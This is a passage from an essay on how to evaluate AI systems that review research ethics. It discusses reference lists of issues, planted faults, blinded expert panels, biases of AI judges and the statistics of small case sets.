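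These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement. Trace and Kolstoe counted every subject a committee discussed, even if the remark was favourable, and many of the rarer themes were requests to reword a form. The committees also knew they were taking part in an exercise and couldn't question the researchers.

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) avoided both problems in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*. They submitted one trial to 12 British committees whose members did not know about the other submissions. The trial would compare stopping and continuing milk feeds when premature babies receive blood transfusions, and would enrol every eligible baby unless the parents opted out. Nine committees questioned the opt-out consent. The researchers gave each committee the same defence of it. Nine of the 12 then approved the trial, and three rejected it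 because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

Most of these committees found the same issue but disagreed about its weight, so a reference list could include opt-out consent even though no answer key could settle the verdict. Other disagreements have a correct answer. In the herbal medicine exercise, committees interpreted "storage" in Britain's Human Tissue Act differently, and a lawyer could tell them who was right. A reference list is most useful if it records which kind of disagreement each entry involves.

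Agreement between models can't replace the missing answer key. Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024) gave three models 1,248 multiple-choice questions that the models had written, and gave 12 physicians a tenth of them (*Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*). The models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time, the physicians with each other 55.9%, and the models with the physicians 57.9%. Soffer and colleagues suggest that this consistency could make models useful as consultants. But the models may agree only because they share assumptions, and the physicians' disagreement may reflect real differences in values.

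### Lists written by experts

The most direct way to build a reference list is to have several experts review the dossier separately and then merge their lists. They can settle disputed entries in a meeting or through a Delphi process, which is a survey in rounds. Each expert anonymously rates whether each entry is a real issue and how serious it is. The organiser then shows everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons for them, and the experts rate again. The final list contains the entries that reach a preset level of agreement, such as 75%. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior member to dominate, but experts may still move towards the majority without being persuaded.

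The required level of agreement strongly affects the scores. In the herbal medicine exercise, an average committee discussed about 24 themes, including five of the eight most common. If all 130 themes formed the reference list, the committee would cover 18% of it. If only the eight most common themes counted, it would cover 63%. Both figures are inflated because each committee contributed to the list it is scored against.

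A strict agreement threshold removes idiosyncratic requests, but it also removes issues that only one expert knew enough to notice. A panel without a geneticist might drop misattributed parentage, and a system that correctly raised it would then score lower on precision. It seems better to keep a core list of issues that every review should cover and a longer list of defensible concerns that earn credit but are optional. Neither list will include issues that the whole panel overlooked.

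### Two ethicists and ten model reports

Early tests of single models as ethics reviewers mostly assessed whether their answers were sensible. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan published the best-known tests in 2024, including the one the Chat-IRB proposal drew on, which tested four models on seven case studies. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) summarises their conclusion that models can check proposals against guidelines and flag compliance problems, but complex decisions need human expertise. The models they tested are now several generations old. *EthicAlly* (2025), which presents a prototype adviser for the social sciences and humanities, still found little empirical research on whether concerns about AI in ethics review were justified.

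*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) compared models with ethicists on the same research proposal. In the proposal, researchers wanted to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products, and study how the language in them had changed since 2020. They planned to transcribe the videos and sort the themes partly with ChatGPT. The university's review board had already approved the project as exempt.

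One ethicist had worked on clinical trials for more than ten years, and the other was a philosophy professor who had served on ethics committees for more than five. They received the 1,700-word proposal, instructions to write 500 to 1,000 words, and a list of common topics such as consent, privacy and conflicts of interest. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet received nearly the same instructions and wrote five reports each. Two of the researchers sorted the concerns in all 12 reports into 15 issues and discussed their disagreements until they settled them.

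| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o reports (of 5) | Claude reports (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in data collection | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerable study population | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Justification for waiving consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in selecting subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Transparent methods | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance with platform rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
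| Fit between question and methods | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental impact of the AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the study involves human subjects at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Plan for sharing the findings | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Conflict of interest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The paper gives conflicting counts for mentions of the plan for sharing the findings. Its table lists five for GPT-4o and none for Claude. The figures above come from the text and fit the reported average of 7.6 issues per report for both models.

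Together, the ethicists raised 12 issues (the text gives the total as 11 but lists 12). The clinical trials expert named five and the philosopher ten, with only three in common. GPT-4o's reports included an average of 6.2 of the philosopher's ten issues and Claude's an average of 5.6, compared with the clinical trials expert's three. Of the clinical trials expert's five issues, the philosopher and GPT-4o each included three, and Claude included an average of 3.4. The models therefore matched each ethicist at least as well as the ethicists matched each other. This comparison slightly favours the models because the clinical trials expert's list was so short.

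Hey and colleagues stress that more issues don't make a better review, and that a good review of a harmless study might list none. They suspect the models so often listed eight issues because of the usual length of their answers, not because of anything in the proposal. The study cannot measure precision because it reports no expert judgement of the issues that only the models raised. For instance, the models raised data security although the proposal promised secure storage. This may have been a fair request for details or a standard remark they would make about any study.

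The result is encouraging for a single reviewer with a plain prompt, but it comes from one short proposal. It also shows that if only one ethicist supplied the answer key, which issues counted as missed would depend heavily on who that ethicist was. Judged against the philosopher's list, the clinical trials expert would have missed seven of ten issues.

### Faults planted in advance

An evaluator can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting the issues. In the sleep study, the evaluator could delete the sentence that lets students withdraw, or make the protocol and the consent form give different periods for keeping the location data. The evaluator then knows of at least these faults and can count how many each system finds.

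The most careful recent example comes from peer review. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. A language model proposed the errors, which were subtle, clear or blatant and involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as consistency. A program accepted an edit only if the text it replaced appeared exactly once and the paper still compiled. The team made three faulty copies of each paper, usually with four errors each, and kept a clean copy to measure false alarms.

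They compared single models with Skepthical, a system of specialist agents that retrieves cited papers and checks calculations with software. The table shows the share of planted errors detected by Skepthical and by GPT-5.5, the best single model.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, Skepthical's full instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
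| GPT-5.5, shorter version of those instructions | 68.9% | 76.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Skepthical's advantage over the shorter instructions was not significant in either field. The choice of model mattered far more. With the same one-sentence prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

An ethics test would need some changes to this design. The check on each edit should ensure that the deleted safeguard doesn't appear elsewhere in the dossier, because if it does, a reviewer would be right to raise no concern. Severity should be rated by potential harm, since an ethical issue can be very hard to notice and still be the most harmful one in the dossier. In the benchmark, severity mostly means how blatant an error is within its type, and even that did not always predict detection. Among general errors in the machine learning papers,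 reviewers found 71% of the subtle ones, such as typos, but only 45% of the clear ones, such as a method that didn't match the results.

Planting also favours faults that can be introduced by editing one passage. A contradiction between two documents is easy to plant, but the risk to the students' partners comes from the whole design of the sleep study, even if no single sentence is faulty. The list of planted faults contains only what its author thought of, so a system could find them all and still overlook the same things as the author. The clean copies also have real faults, so when a reviewer flags something in one, someone still has to decide whether it is a false alarm.

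### Records of real decisions

Past decisions provide a list of ethical issues that was not written for the test. Similarly, *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* tested Gemini and DeepSeek models on authorship disputes from the published cases of the Committee on Publication Ethics, an organisation that advises journals. Such records reflect real problems and consequences, and using them takes little expert time.

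Minutes are less complete than they seem. Trace and Kolstoe found that the minutes they analysed varied widely in quality. Some stated under a heading that there were no issues, then listed issues of that kind among the reasons for the decision. In many, the decision section was much more detailed than the account of the discussion. If the investigator resolved a concern in conversation, the minutes may not record it, so a system that raises it would seem to be wrong.

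Committee records, like the past decisions used for comparison in the Chat-IRB proposal, reflect a committee's oversights as well as its habits. In the herbal medicine exercise, 37 of the 130 themes concerned changes to the information sheet. A list taken from one committee's letter could therefore reward an AI system for asking for the same wording. With published cases, a model's training data may also have included both the case and the advice. Planting faults in unpublished dossiers avoids these problems, and combining planted faults with independent expert reviews would cover more than any one kind of list.

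### When two concerns count as one

Once there is a list of issues, someone has to check which ones each review found. Suppose the list includes "the app's location records could reveal where students' partners live". A reviewer who asks for "better privacy protection" has covered the general topic, but a researcher could follow that advice by encrypting the data, which might not fix the problem. A reasonable rule is to count a match only if both concerns involve the same people at risk, the same cause and a problem that the same change would fix. The wording and heading can differ.

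A looser rule raises everyone's coverage and hides differences between systems. Hey and colleagues used broad categories, so two reports could get credit for "vulnerable study population" even if only one explained how the study might harm the children. Categories can also separate related points. One ethicist doubted that the project involved human subjects who would need to consent, and the other wanted a justification for waiving consent. The study counted these as two issues, though both concern why nobody would ask the children or their parents for consent.

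One point in a review can cover several entries on the list, and several points can cover the same entry. Coverage should therefore count entries on the list, and precision should count the review's points after duplicates are merged. Two people who don't know which system wrote the review should separately match points to entries, using a rule fixed before they see the outputs, and report how often they agreed.

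Language models can do much of this work if the list is specific. Zubeldia and colleagues had three models from different companies decide whether each review had detected each planted error, and all three agreed in 93.5% of cases. One of the researchers then made the same decisions for a randomly chosen paper, without knowing the models' decisions or which system had written each review. The researcher and the models agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the models counted a detection that the researcher rejected, so the detection rate was 34.8% by the models' count and 31.1% by the researcher's. This difference is small, but it could matter when two systems are only a few points apart. It might also be larger in ethics, where a vague remark about consent can seem to match many different issues.

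The models were much less reliable at judging points outside the list. When they assessed general concerns about the clean copies, the correlations between their votes ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for matching. The researchers did not compare these judgements with a human's. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* similarly found that models rating research abstracts were markedly less reliable on subjective criteria.

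People should therefore judge the unmatched points in an ethics review. Masked experts could read the part of the dossier relevant to each point and decide whether the point is a valid addition, unfounded or impossible to settle from the documents. They should do this for every system, because a team that looks for valid additions only in its own system's output will give that system an unfair advantage. If experts later compare whole reviews side by side without a list, they still need these judgements to know whether a long review is thorough.

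### A worked example

Suppose a reference list has 12 issues. A committee-style system raises 20 separate points, of which nine match the list, five are valid additions and six are unfounded. A single reviewer raises eight points, of which seven match and one is a valid addition. Strict precision counts only matches as correct, while adjudicated precision also counts valid additions.

| Measure | Committee | Single reviewer |
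|---|---|---|
| Coverage (recall) | 9/12 = 75% | 7/12 = 58% |
| Strict precision | 9/20 = 45% | 7/8 = 88% |
| Adjudicated precision | 14/20 = 70% | 8/8 = 100% |

The committee finds more issues, but the single reviewer's findings are more often right. The F1 score combines both measures, and which of the same two reviews scores higher depends on how the evaluator treats valid issues missing from the original list. With the original list and strict precision, the single reviewer scores 70 and the committee 56. If the evaluator adds the six valid issues that were missing, assuming they are all different, the list grows to 18. The committee then covers 14 of them (78%) and the single reviewer eight (44%), and the committee scores 74 to the single reviewer's 62.

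So far, a missing telephone number counts as much as a fatal drug interaction. Suppose instead that experts classify three of the original issues as serious, four as moderate, and five as minor. Serious issues are worth five points each, moderate issues two, and minor issues one, for a total of 28 points.

| | Committee | Single reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious issues found | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Moderate issues found | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
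| Minor issues found | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Weighted coverage | 20/28 = 71% | 23/28 = 82% |

The single reviewer now has the better coverage, although it found two fewer issues. If the committee had found the third serious issue instead of one of the minor ones, it would have scored 24 points and won. The result also depends on the weights, because with the findings in the table, the single reviewer leads only if a serious issue is worth more than two points.

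Valid additions and false alarms can reverse the result again. If all the additions are minor, the committee scores 25 points and the single reviewer 24. The committee loses that lead if handling its six false alarms places a total burden on the researchers and the ethics office that outweighs the value of one minor issue. If one of the committee's additions is serious, it scores 29 points, and the burden would have to be five times as large to cancel its lead.

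## How expert panels compare outputs side by side

In a side-by-side comparison, experts read two or more reviews of the same dossier together, judge which is better and explain why. Unlike a weighted score, this doesn't require anyone to decide how many minor issues equal a serious one. Experts can weigh a missed drug interaction against five sound remarks about the consent form without giving either a number. But they may prefer a review for its length, confident tone or familiar format rather than its content, so the organisers have to control these factors as far as they can.

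### Forty-four authors and three AI reports

The best model for such a study comes from economics. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) compares three AI reports on each of 44 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Authors ranked the reports on their own paper by how useful they were for improving it. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model, one of the most capable available. The other two came from multi-agent debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, which Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. They registered their plan in advance, hid which system had written each report, and held all three reports to a common length and template.

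On average, the authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95), although paper-workshop used about thirty times as many tokens. If every author ranked all three reports without ties, the average ranks were about 1.59 for the single pass, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research. With no preference, all three would have averaged 2. The single pass had a clear lead, but many authors must have ranked one of the debate tools first.

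Each author judged all three reports on the same paper, so an easy paper or a lenient author could not give one system an advantage. The registered plan prevented Havranek and Irsova from choosing a measure that suited their tools after seeing the results. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the results anyway, since their own tools lost.

An ethics study could copy nearly all of this, but it needs judges who are independent of the researcher and have looked for problems themselves. The researcher who submits a protocol knows it best, as an author knows a paper, but also wants quick approval and may find a review useful because it asks for little. Usefulness ratings also don't account for harms that the reviews miss. If all three reviews of the sleep study overlook the students' partners, the professor has no reason to mark any of them down, and the partners have no say in the ranking. Havranek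 and Irsova studied finished papers, and they treat whether AI should referee papers as a separate question.

### Choosing the cases and the panel

The organisers should choose the cases before any system has reviewed them, and record how they chose. Otherwise they may pick cases on which the committee happened to do well, perhaps without meaning to. The set should include both routine and difficult studies, and one or two with hardly any problems. To sort cases by difficulty, the organisers could follow the method Mitsuyama and colleagues used for 60 medical dilemmas. Three researchers separately noted how hard each case was and which ethical principles it involved, then settled their differences.

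The plan should also fix the model versions, the prompts and which run will be judged. A team that runs its committee five times and submits the best report compares the committee's best work with the single reviewer's average. Publishing the plan beforehand takes little effort. *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing*, the test on authorship disputes, registered its protocol in a public archive.

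The panel should include ethicists, clinicians, lawyers and lay members, as human committees do, because each can spot different problems. A clinician can tell whether a dose is dangerous, a lawyer whether a cited regulation exists, and a lay member whether a participant would understand the consent form. Each dossier should have at least one panel member who knows its field. Nobody who built either system or wrote the dossiers should take part.

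Before opening any AI review, each member should read the dossier and privately list its problems. These notes needn't be complete, unlike an agreed reference list. They give each expert something to compare with the reviews, and they can reveal an issue that every system missed. Without them, an expert may overlook a problem that two fluent reviews both omit.

The experts should also settle which topics apply before they see the outputs. King and Worthington (2026) did this in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, which compared AI and human reviews of 124 draft papers. The judge, another AI model, decided from the paper alone which topics were relevant, so a paper without figures was not judged on its figures. On an ethics panel, this would stop an expert from rewarding a long passage on data transfers abroad when the study sends no data abroad.

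### Hiding which system wrote what

A source label can change how people judge the same text. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people received identical moral advice labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. Among those who read an argument for the advice and followed it, the ChatGPT label raised the average plausibility rating from 3.79 to 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6. It also lowered the rating of the source's moral authority from 3.19 to 2.79.

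*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Before reading any advice, 72.6% of participants preferred to hear from a human expert. Other participants read both answers and chose the more useful one. They preferred Appiah's 53.2% of the time when they could see who had written each answer, and 46.3% when they couldn't. The labels "committee" and "single model" could have a similar effect, since a committee sounds more thorough.

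Masking the source of an answer doesn't always change how experts rate it. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five hospital physicians gave AI answers to their clinical questions a median satisfaction score of 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew the source. But the two stages used different questions, and in the unmasked stage the physicians had questioned the models themselves, so the study does not isolate the effect of knowing the source. Masking is still worth using because it takes little effort.

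Raters may still be able to identify the source of an unlabelled output. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. The raters preferred GPT-4's evaluations to people's, but when asked to tell them apart, they did better than chance. A wrong guess can also influence a judgement. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had written them.

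Phrases such as "the legal expert objects" make a committee's report especially easy to recognise, so the organisers should remove role names, vote counts and remarks about other reviewers. After judging, each expert should guess which system wrote each review. If most guesses are right, the masking has failed, and the organisers can check whether experts who guessed wrongly had the same preferences as the rest. This check is imperfect, because an expert who expects committees to do better may guess that the review they preferred came from a committee.

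### The same length, template and order

Committees tend to write more than single reviewers, and a long report can look thorough regardless of its content. Using the same template for both reduces this advantage. Each entry could describe the problem, quote the relevant passage in the dossier, identify who might be harmed and recommend a change, and each review could be limited to eight entries. Each system should choose its own entries under the same instruction, because if a team member shortens the reports by hand, that person's preferences will affect the comparison.

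A limit can also hide better coverage. If the limit is eight issues, a committee that finds twelve real ones will submit the same number as a single reviewer that finds eight, and the experts will never see the other four. The same may have happened to the debate tools in Havranek and Irsova's study, if they found more good points than the template had room for. The organisers should therefore measure coverage by checking the full lists against a reference list, and use the reviews of equal length to compare which problems each system put first and how well it explained them. They could also give the uncut reports to a second group of experts. If that group favours the committee and the first doesn't, the preference depends on the extra material, and the experts' comments should show whether they valued its content or only its length.

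King and Worthington checked the effect of length after the fact. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their lead when the comparison included only reviews of similar length. This check works with 134 pairs of reviews, but a study with ten cases might have only two or three pairs of similar length.

The organisers should randomise the order of the reviews, and the letters that label them, for each expert and each case. If review A is always the committee's, an expert who recognises it once will recognise it in all ten cases. Experts also get tired, so the order of the cases should vary between experts too.

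### Three criteria that experts can apply

Experts who are asked only to choose the better review may each define "better" differently. The table adapts the three criteria from Mirror's expert comparison and adds examples from the sleep study so raters can apply them consistently.

| Criterion | What the expert should ask | A strong entry | A weak entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient issues found | Does the review identify the problems that should change whether or how the study goes ahead? | The professor will know which of her students refused. | The study raises issues of autonomy. |
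| Coherent reasoning | Does each concern follow from facts in the dossier and a stated reason, without contradicting other entries? | A location every minute shows where a student sleeps, so removing names does not make the data anonymous. | The data are anonymous, but participants could be identified from them. |
| Recommendations that can be acted on | Would the researcher know what to change, and could the committee check it? | Have a colleague outside the department recruit and keep the list of refusals. | Take care to avoid pressure. |

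For the first criterion, experts should compare the review with their own notes and record serious omissions separately from unfounded concerns. The second criterion is logic, and an expert can find the reasoning coherent while disagreeing with the conclusion. Experts should apply the third with some caution because a precise recommendation can be wrong. For example, a recommendation that the professor delete all data after 30 days is easy to act on but might make the study useless.

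Good scores on these criteria should not cancel out a dangerous mistake. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), which compares a multi-agent system for economic theory with a plain AI assistant, scored failures separately from merits. Two evaluators rated the severity of five kinds of failure from 0 to 3 and the merits of the work from 1 to 5. On average over five tasks, the multi-agent system's failures were 0.42 points less severe and its overall usefulness was 0.50 points higher. One task contained a deliberate false premise to test whether the system would detect it before building on it. An ethics panel could keep a similar record of failures, including invented regulations, misread passages and safeguards that the dossier doesn't contain.

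### Private judgements before discussion

Each expert should judge the reviews independently and submit the results before the panel meets. As in committees of AI agents, people who hear a confident colleague first may give up a sound view or never mention it. The experts should comment on each review, then rate it on the three criteria, and finally rank the reviews. An expert who starts with the ranking may write comments mainly to justify it.

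Ratings and direct choices can give different results. In a pilot study, Meincke and colleagues had some people rate pieces of advice one at a time from 1 to 7 and others choose between two answers to the same dilemma. The ratings did not differ significantly between GPT-4 and Appiah, but people choosing between the two preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. A direct choice can reveal a small difference that ratings hide when some raters are strict and others generous. However, it does not show whether both answers are good or both are poor, which an ethics office needs to know when deciding whether to use either system.

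The panel can then meet to discuss the cases its members disagreed on. A member who thought a review had invented a safeguard may learn that the safeguard appears in an appendix. Members can revise their judgements afterwards, but the organisers should keep both versions and ask members to explain each change. They should not press for a consensus, because a disagreement can be a finding. For example, the lawyer may prefer one review because it identifies a legal breach, while the lay member prefers another because participants could understand it.

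### The pull of fluent moral writing

People tend to rate AI advice on moral questions highly, but it is uncertain how much of this is due to the advice and how much to the writing. In the best-known study, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, Dillion and colleagues had 900 people in the United States rate GPT-4o's and Appiah's advice on 50 dilemmas from his column. On average, raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and equally nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which Dillion and colleagues think could explain some but not all of the difference.

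The study measures perceived moral expertise, and a panel of ethicists might have judged the same answers differently. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone who reads a question and its answers quickly may not appreciate a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought. Terwiesch, who worked on the study with Meincke, says in the same article that an AI's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery, because a persuasive writer can convince readers that the advice is good.

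*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that LLM answers seem morally superior because of their style. It points out that the human answers in the original study came from university undergraduates. The raters compared only ten pairs of answers, so a polished paragraph from GPT-4 may have won because the student's paragraph was careless.

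One way to test for the effect of style is to make the texts sound alike. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style example and used only dilemmas published after the model's release, so it could not have read his answers. The pilot had 17 experts, most of them academics and the rest clergy. Those who had to choose preferred GPT-4's advice in 55.5% of cases, a difference from 50% that could easily be chance. Lay participants preferred it in 59.6%. The lead is smaller than Dillion's ratings might suggest, but the two studies used different models and questions, so this does not show how much of the earlier result was due to style.

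King and Worthington took the opposite approach and had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Turner reports that the AI reviews still won, so polish was not the main reason in that comparison. For an ethics study, one program could rewrite both the committee's and the single reviewer's reports in the same plain style. Someone would have to check each rewrite against the original, because the program could change "this may identify participants" to "this identifies participants", and the experts would then be judging the program's mistake.

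Ben Shitrit and colleagues gave their physicians masked answers in the same layout, length and language style, and separately checked the 1,755 papers cited across both stages of the study. The physicians' satisfaction was unrelated to whether the citations were accurate or relevant. They were busy practitioners, and few people look up every reference in an answer that seems right. An ethics panel should have someone check the citations and quotations and give the results to the members before they make their final judgements.

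### From comments to findings

Free-form comments explain why experts preferred a review, but a reader can't learn much from a few attractive quotations. To use the comments as evidence, researchers code them by attaching a short label to each passage that makes a point, then group related codes into themes. The table shows how this could work with three invented comments on the sleep study.

| Comment | Code | Theme |
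|---|---|---|
| Only B noticed that the professor would see who refused. | Found pressure on students | Salient issues |
| A asks for "stronger privacy", and I wouldn't know what to do with that. | Vague recommendation | Recommendations |
| B reads like the letters our own committee sends. | Familiar style | Presentation |

Some codes can come from the three criteria, and others should come from the comments themselves. "Familiar style" fits none of the criteria, but if it appears in half the comments that favour the committee, it changes what the preference means. After coding every comment, researchers can count the themes. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) did this with people's written reasons for accepting or rejecting AI in moral roles. The theme that moral situations are too emotional, subjective and complex to leave to a machine appeared in 52% of responses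 about AI that makes moral decisions, and in 33% of responses about AI that only checks compliance with moral rules.

A second coder should label the same comments separately, without seeing the first coder's labels. Neither of them should know which system A or B was. Simple agreement exaggerates how well they did, because two coders who rarely use a label will mostly agree by not using it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

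κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 comments reports a serious omission. Both say yes to 15 and no to 70. The first coder alone says yes to eight, and the second alone says yes to seven. They agree on 85%. By chance they would agree on 0.23 × 0.22 + 0.77 × 0.78, or 65%, so kappa is 0.57. That would be a reason to discuss the 15 disagreements, sharpen the definition of "serious omission" and code again.

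Agreement depends on how difficult the decision is. When two of Ben Shitrit's colleagues separately judged a tenth of the references for relevance to the case, their kappa was 0.91. It is harder to decide whether an ethicist's comment is about a missed issue or poor reasoning, but coders should still agree fairly closely because they are only recording what the comment means. The experts who wrote the comments may disagree for good reasons, so low agreement among them does not mean the study failed.

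A language model can help code the experts' criticisms. The review *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* cites a recommendation that the model apply codes from an existing list, while a researcher reviews them, looks for new ones and interprets the results. It also cites a case in which a model added material of its own when summarising a text. It would seem unwise to use a model to interpret the experts' criticisms if one from the same family wrote one of the ethics reviews.

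Once a pattern emerges, the researchers should look for cases that contradict it, called negative cases. Suppose most comments suggest that the committee is better at noticing risks to vulnerable people. The researchers should then look for dossiers in which only the single reviewer noticed such a risk. If they find two, and both concern people who are not participants, such as a student's partner, they can narrow the finding to a more useful one, that the committee may be better at protecting the participants its roles mention.

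The report should give the outputs, the private judgements, the changes after discussion and the themes for every case. If it includes only a few cases, as with Mirror, readers can't tell whether the others were similar. If space is short, a table with one row per case fits on a page, and the full texts can go in an appendix.

### AI judges in place of experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model choose the better output. In Havranek and Irsova's study, this would have changed the conclusion. They used Gemini as a judge because no model from its family had written any of the three reports, and it would have put paper-workshop first, while the authors preferred the single pass. Authors and AI judges disagreed even more about human-written reports. Authors who remembered the referee report from their journal usually ranked it first and never last,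 but in a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked it last.

The authors may have favored the referee reports for reasons that didn't apply to the AI judges. They had presumably revised their papers in response to those reports and seen the results, and they may have remembered the criticism more fondly because the papers were then published. But that doesn't explain the reversal among the three AI reports, which were new to them.

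King and Worthington found much closer agreement. In their study, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews and GPT-5.5 was the judge. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). Turner reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors, who judged ten of the pairs without knowing that an AI had written one of the reviews, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

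These results are compatible, because an AI judge may recognise a large difference between two reviews but be unreliable when they are close, as the reports of a committee and a single reviewer may well be. A judge that always prefers the same side is also less informative than the editors, whose four other judgements show that the human reviewer sometimes did at least as well.

Researchers have measured several biases that could affect a comparison between a committee and a single reviewer. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers that a fair judge should call a tie. In one set, the two answers had the same content, but one had formatting such as headings and lists. In another, one answer was longer without being better. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the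 other. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias.

| Judge | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, but two people who judged 30 of the same pairs as the models chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average. Four of the five models chose it in 73% to 97% of those pairs, so a committee's report with a heading for every role would have had an advantage with most of these judges even if its content were no better. None of the models showed more than a negligible preference for whichever answer came first, a bias emphasized in earlier studies. The models are now old, and newer ones may have different biases, which is a reason to test a judge before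 using it.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well as models. But experts can draw on knowledge that a model may lack. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites a finding that AI judges agree with specialists only about two-thirds of the time on tasks that need expert knowledge.

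Using several AI judges and letting them confer probably won't solve the problem. When Wei and colleagues studied eight AI peer reviewers, the models' ratings moved closer together after they read each other's reviews. But the ratings did not become more consistent with those of humans, according to Newsroom America. An AI judge is more useful for testing instructions and templates before the experts start. The organisers could also run one alongside the panel and publish both rankings to show how far it can be trusted on ethics reviews.

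### What ten cases can show

Suppose the panel compares a committee with a single reviewer on ten dossiers, and most experts prefer the committee in eight. If neither system were better, each dossier would be like a coin toss, and ten tosses have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely outcomes. Of these, 45 have eight wins for the committee, ten have nine and one has ten, which makes 56. Another 56 have eight or more wins for the single reviewer, so the two-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided in either direction, is 112/1,024, or 0.109.

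| Cases won, out of ten | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.344 |
| 8 | 0.109 |
| 9 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

The committee needs nine wins out of ten for a significant result at the usual threshold of 0.05, so one expert who changes sides in one close case can decide the outcome of the test. Ties make the test stricter. If the panel can't decide in two cases, eight remain, and the committee would have to win all of them, because seven wins out of eight give a p-value of 0.070.

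A study of ten cases will usually miss a real difference. If the committee is better in 80% of cases, it has only a 38% chance of getting the nine or more wins needed for significance. With 20 cases, it needs 15 wins and has an 80% chance of getting them. If the committee is better in only 60% of cases, the study would need about 200 cases to have the same chance of a significant result. A result of six wins to four therefore does not show that the systems are equally good.

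Adding experts does not solve this, because their judgements of the same case are not independent. If they were, the editors' 26 choices out of 30 for the AI review in King and Worthington's study would give a p-value far below 0.001. But the editors read only ten pairs of reviews. The four judgements against the AI review were enough to lose it the majority in at most two pairs, so it won eight, nine or ten. Counted by pair, the p-value ranges from 0.109 for eight wins to 0.002 for ten. More experts do make the verdict on each case more reliable, and they help to show whether people from different professions want different things from a review.

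Ten cases are enough for a good qualitative study if its conclusions do not depend on frequencies. A single documented case can refute a general claim. For example, the claim that only a committee can notice misattributed parentage is false if even one report from a single AI reviewer raises the issue. One invented safeguard in a committee's report proves that the system's reports need to be checked against the dossier, however good they are on average.

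The comments can also reveal a reason for the experts' preference that a significance test would not, and a developer can then test that reason. Suppose that in seven of the ten cases the experts prefer the committee mainly because it says which page of the protocol to change. The developer could add an instruction to name the page to the single reviewer's prompt and repeat the comparison. If the preference disappears, that instruction has provided the benefit the experts saw in using six agents.

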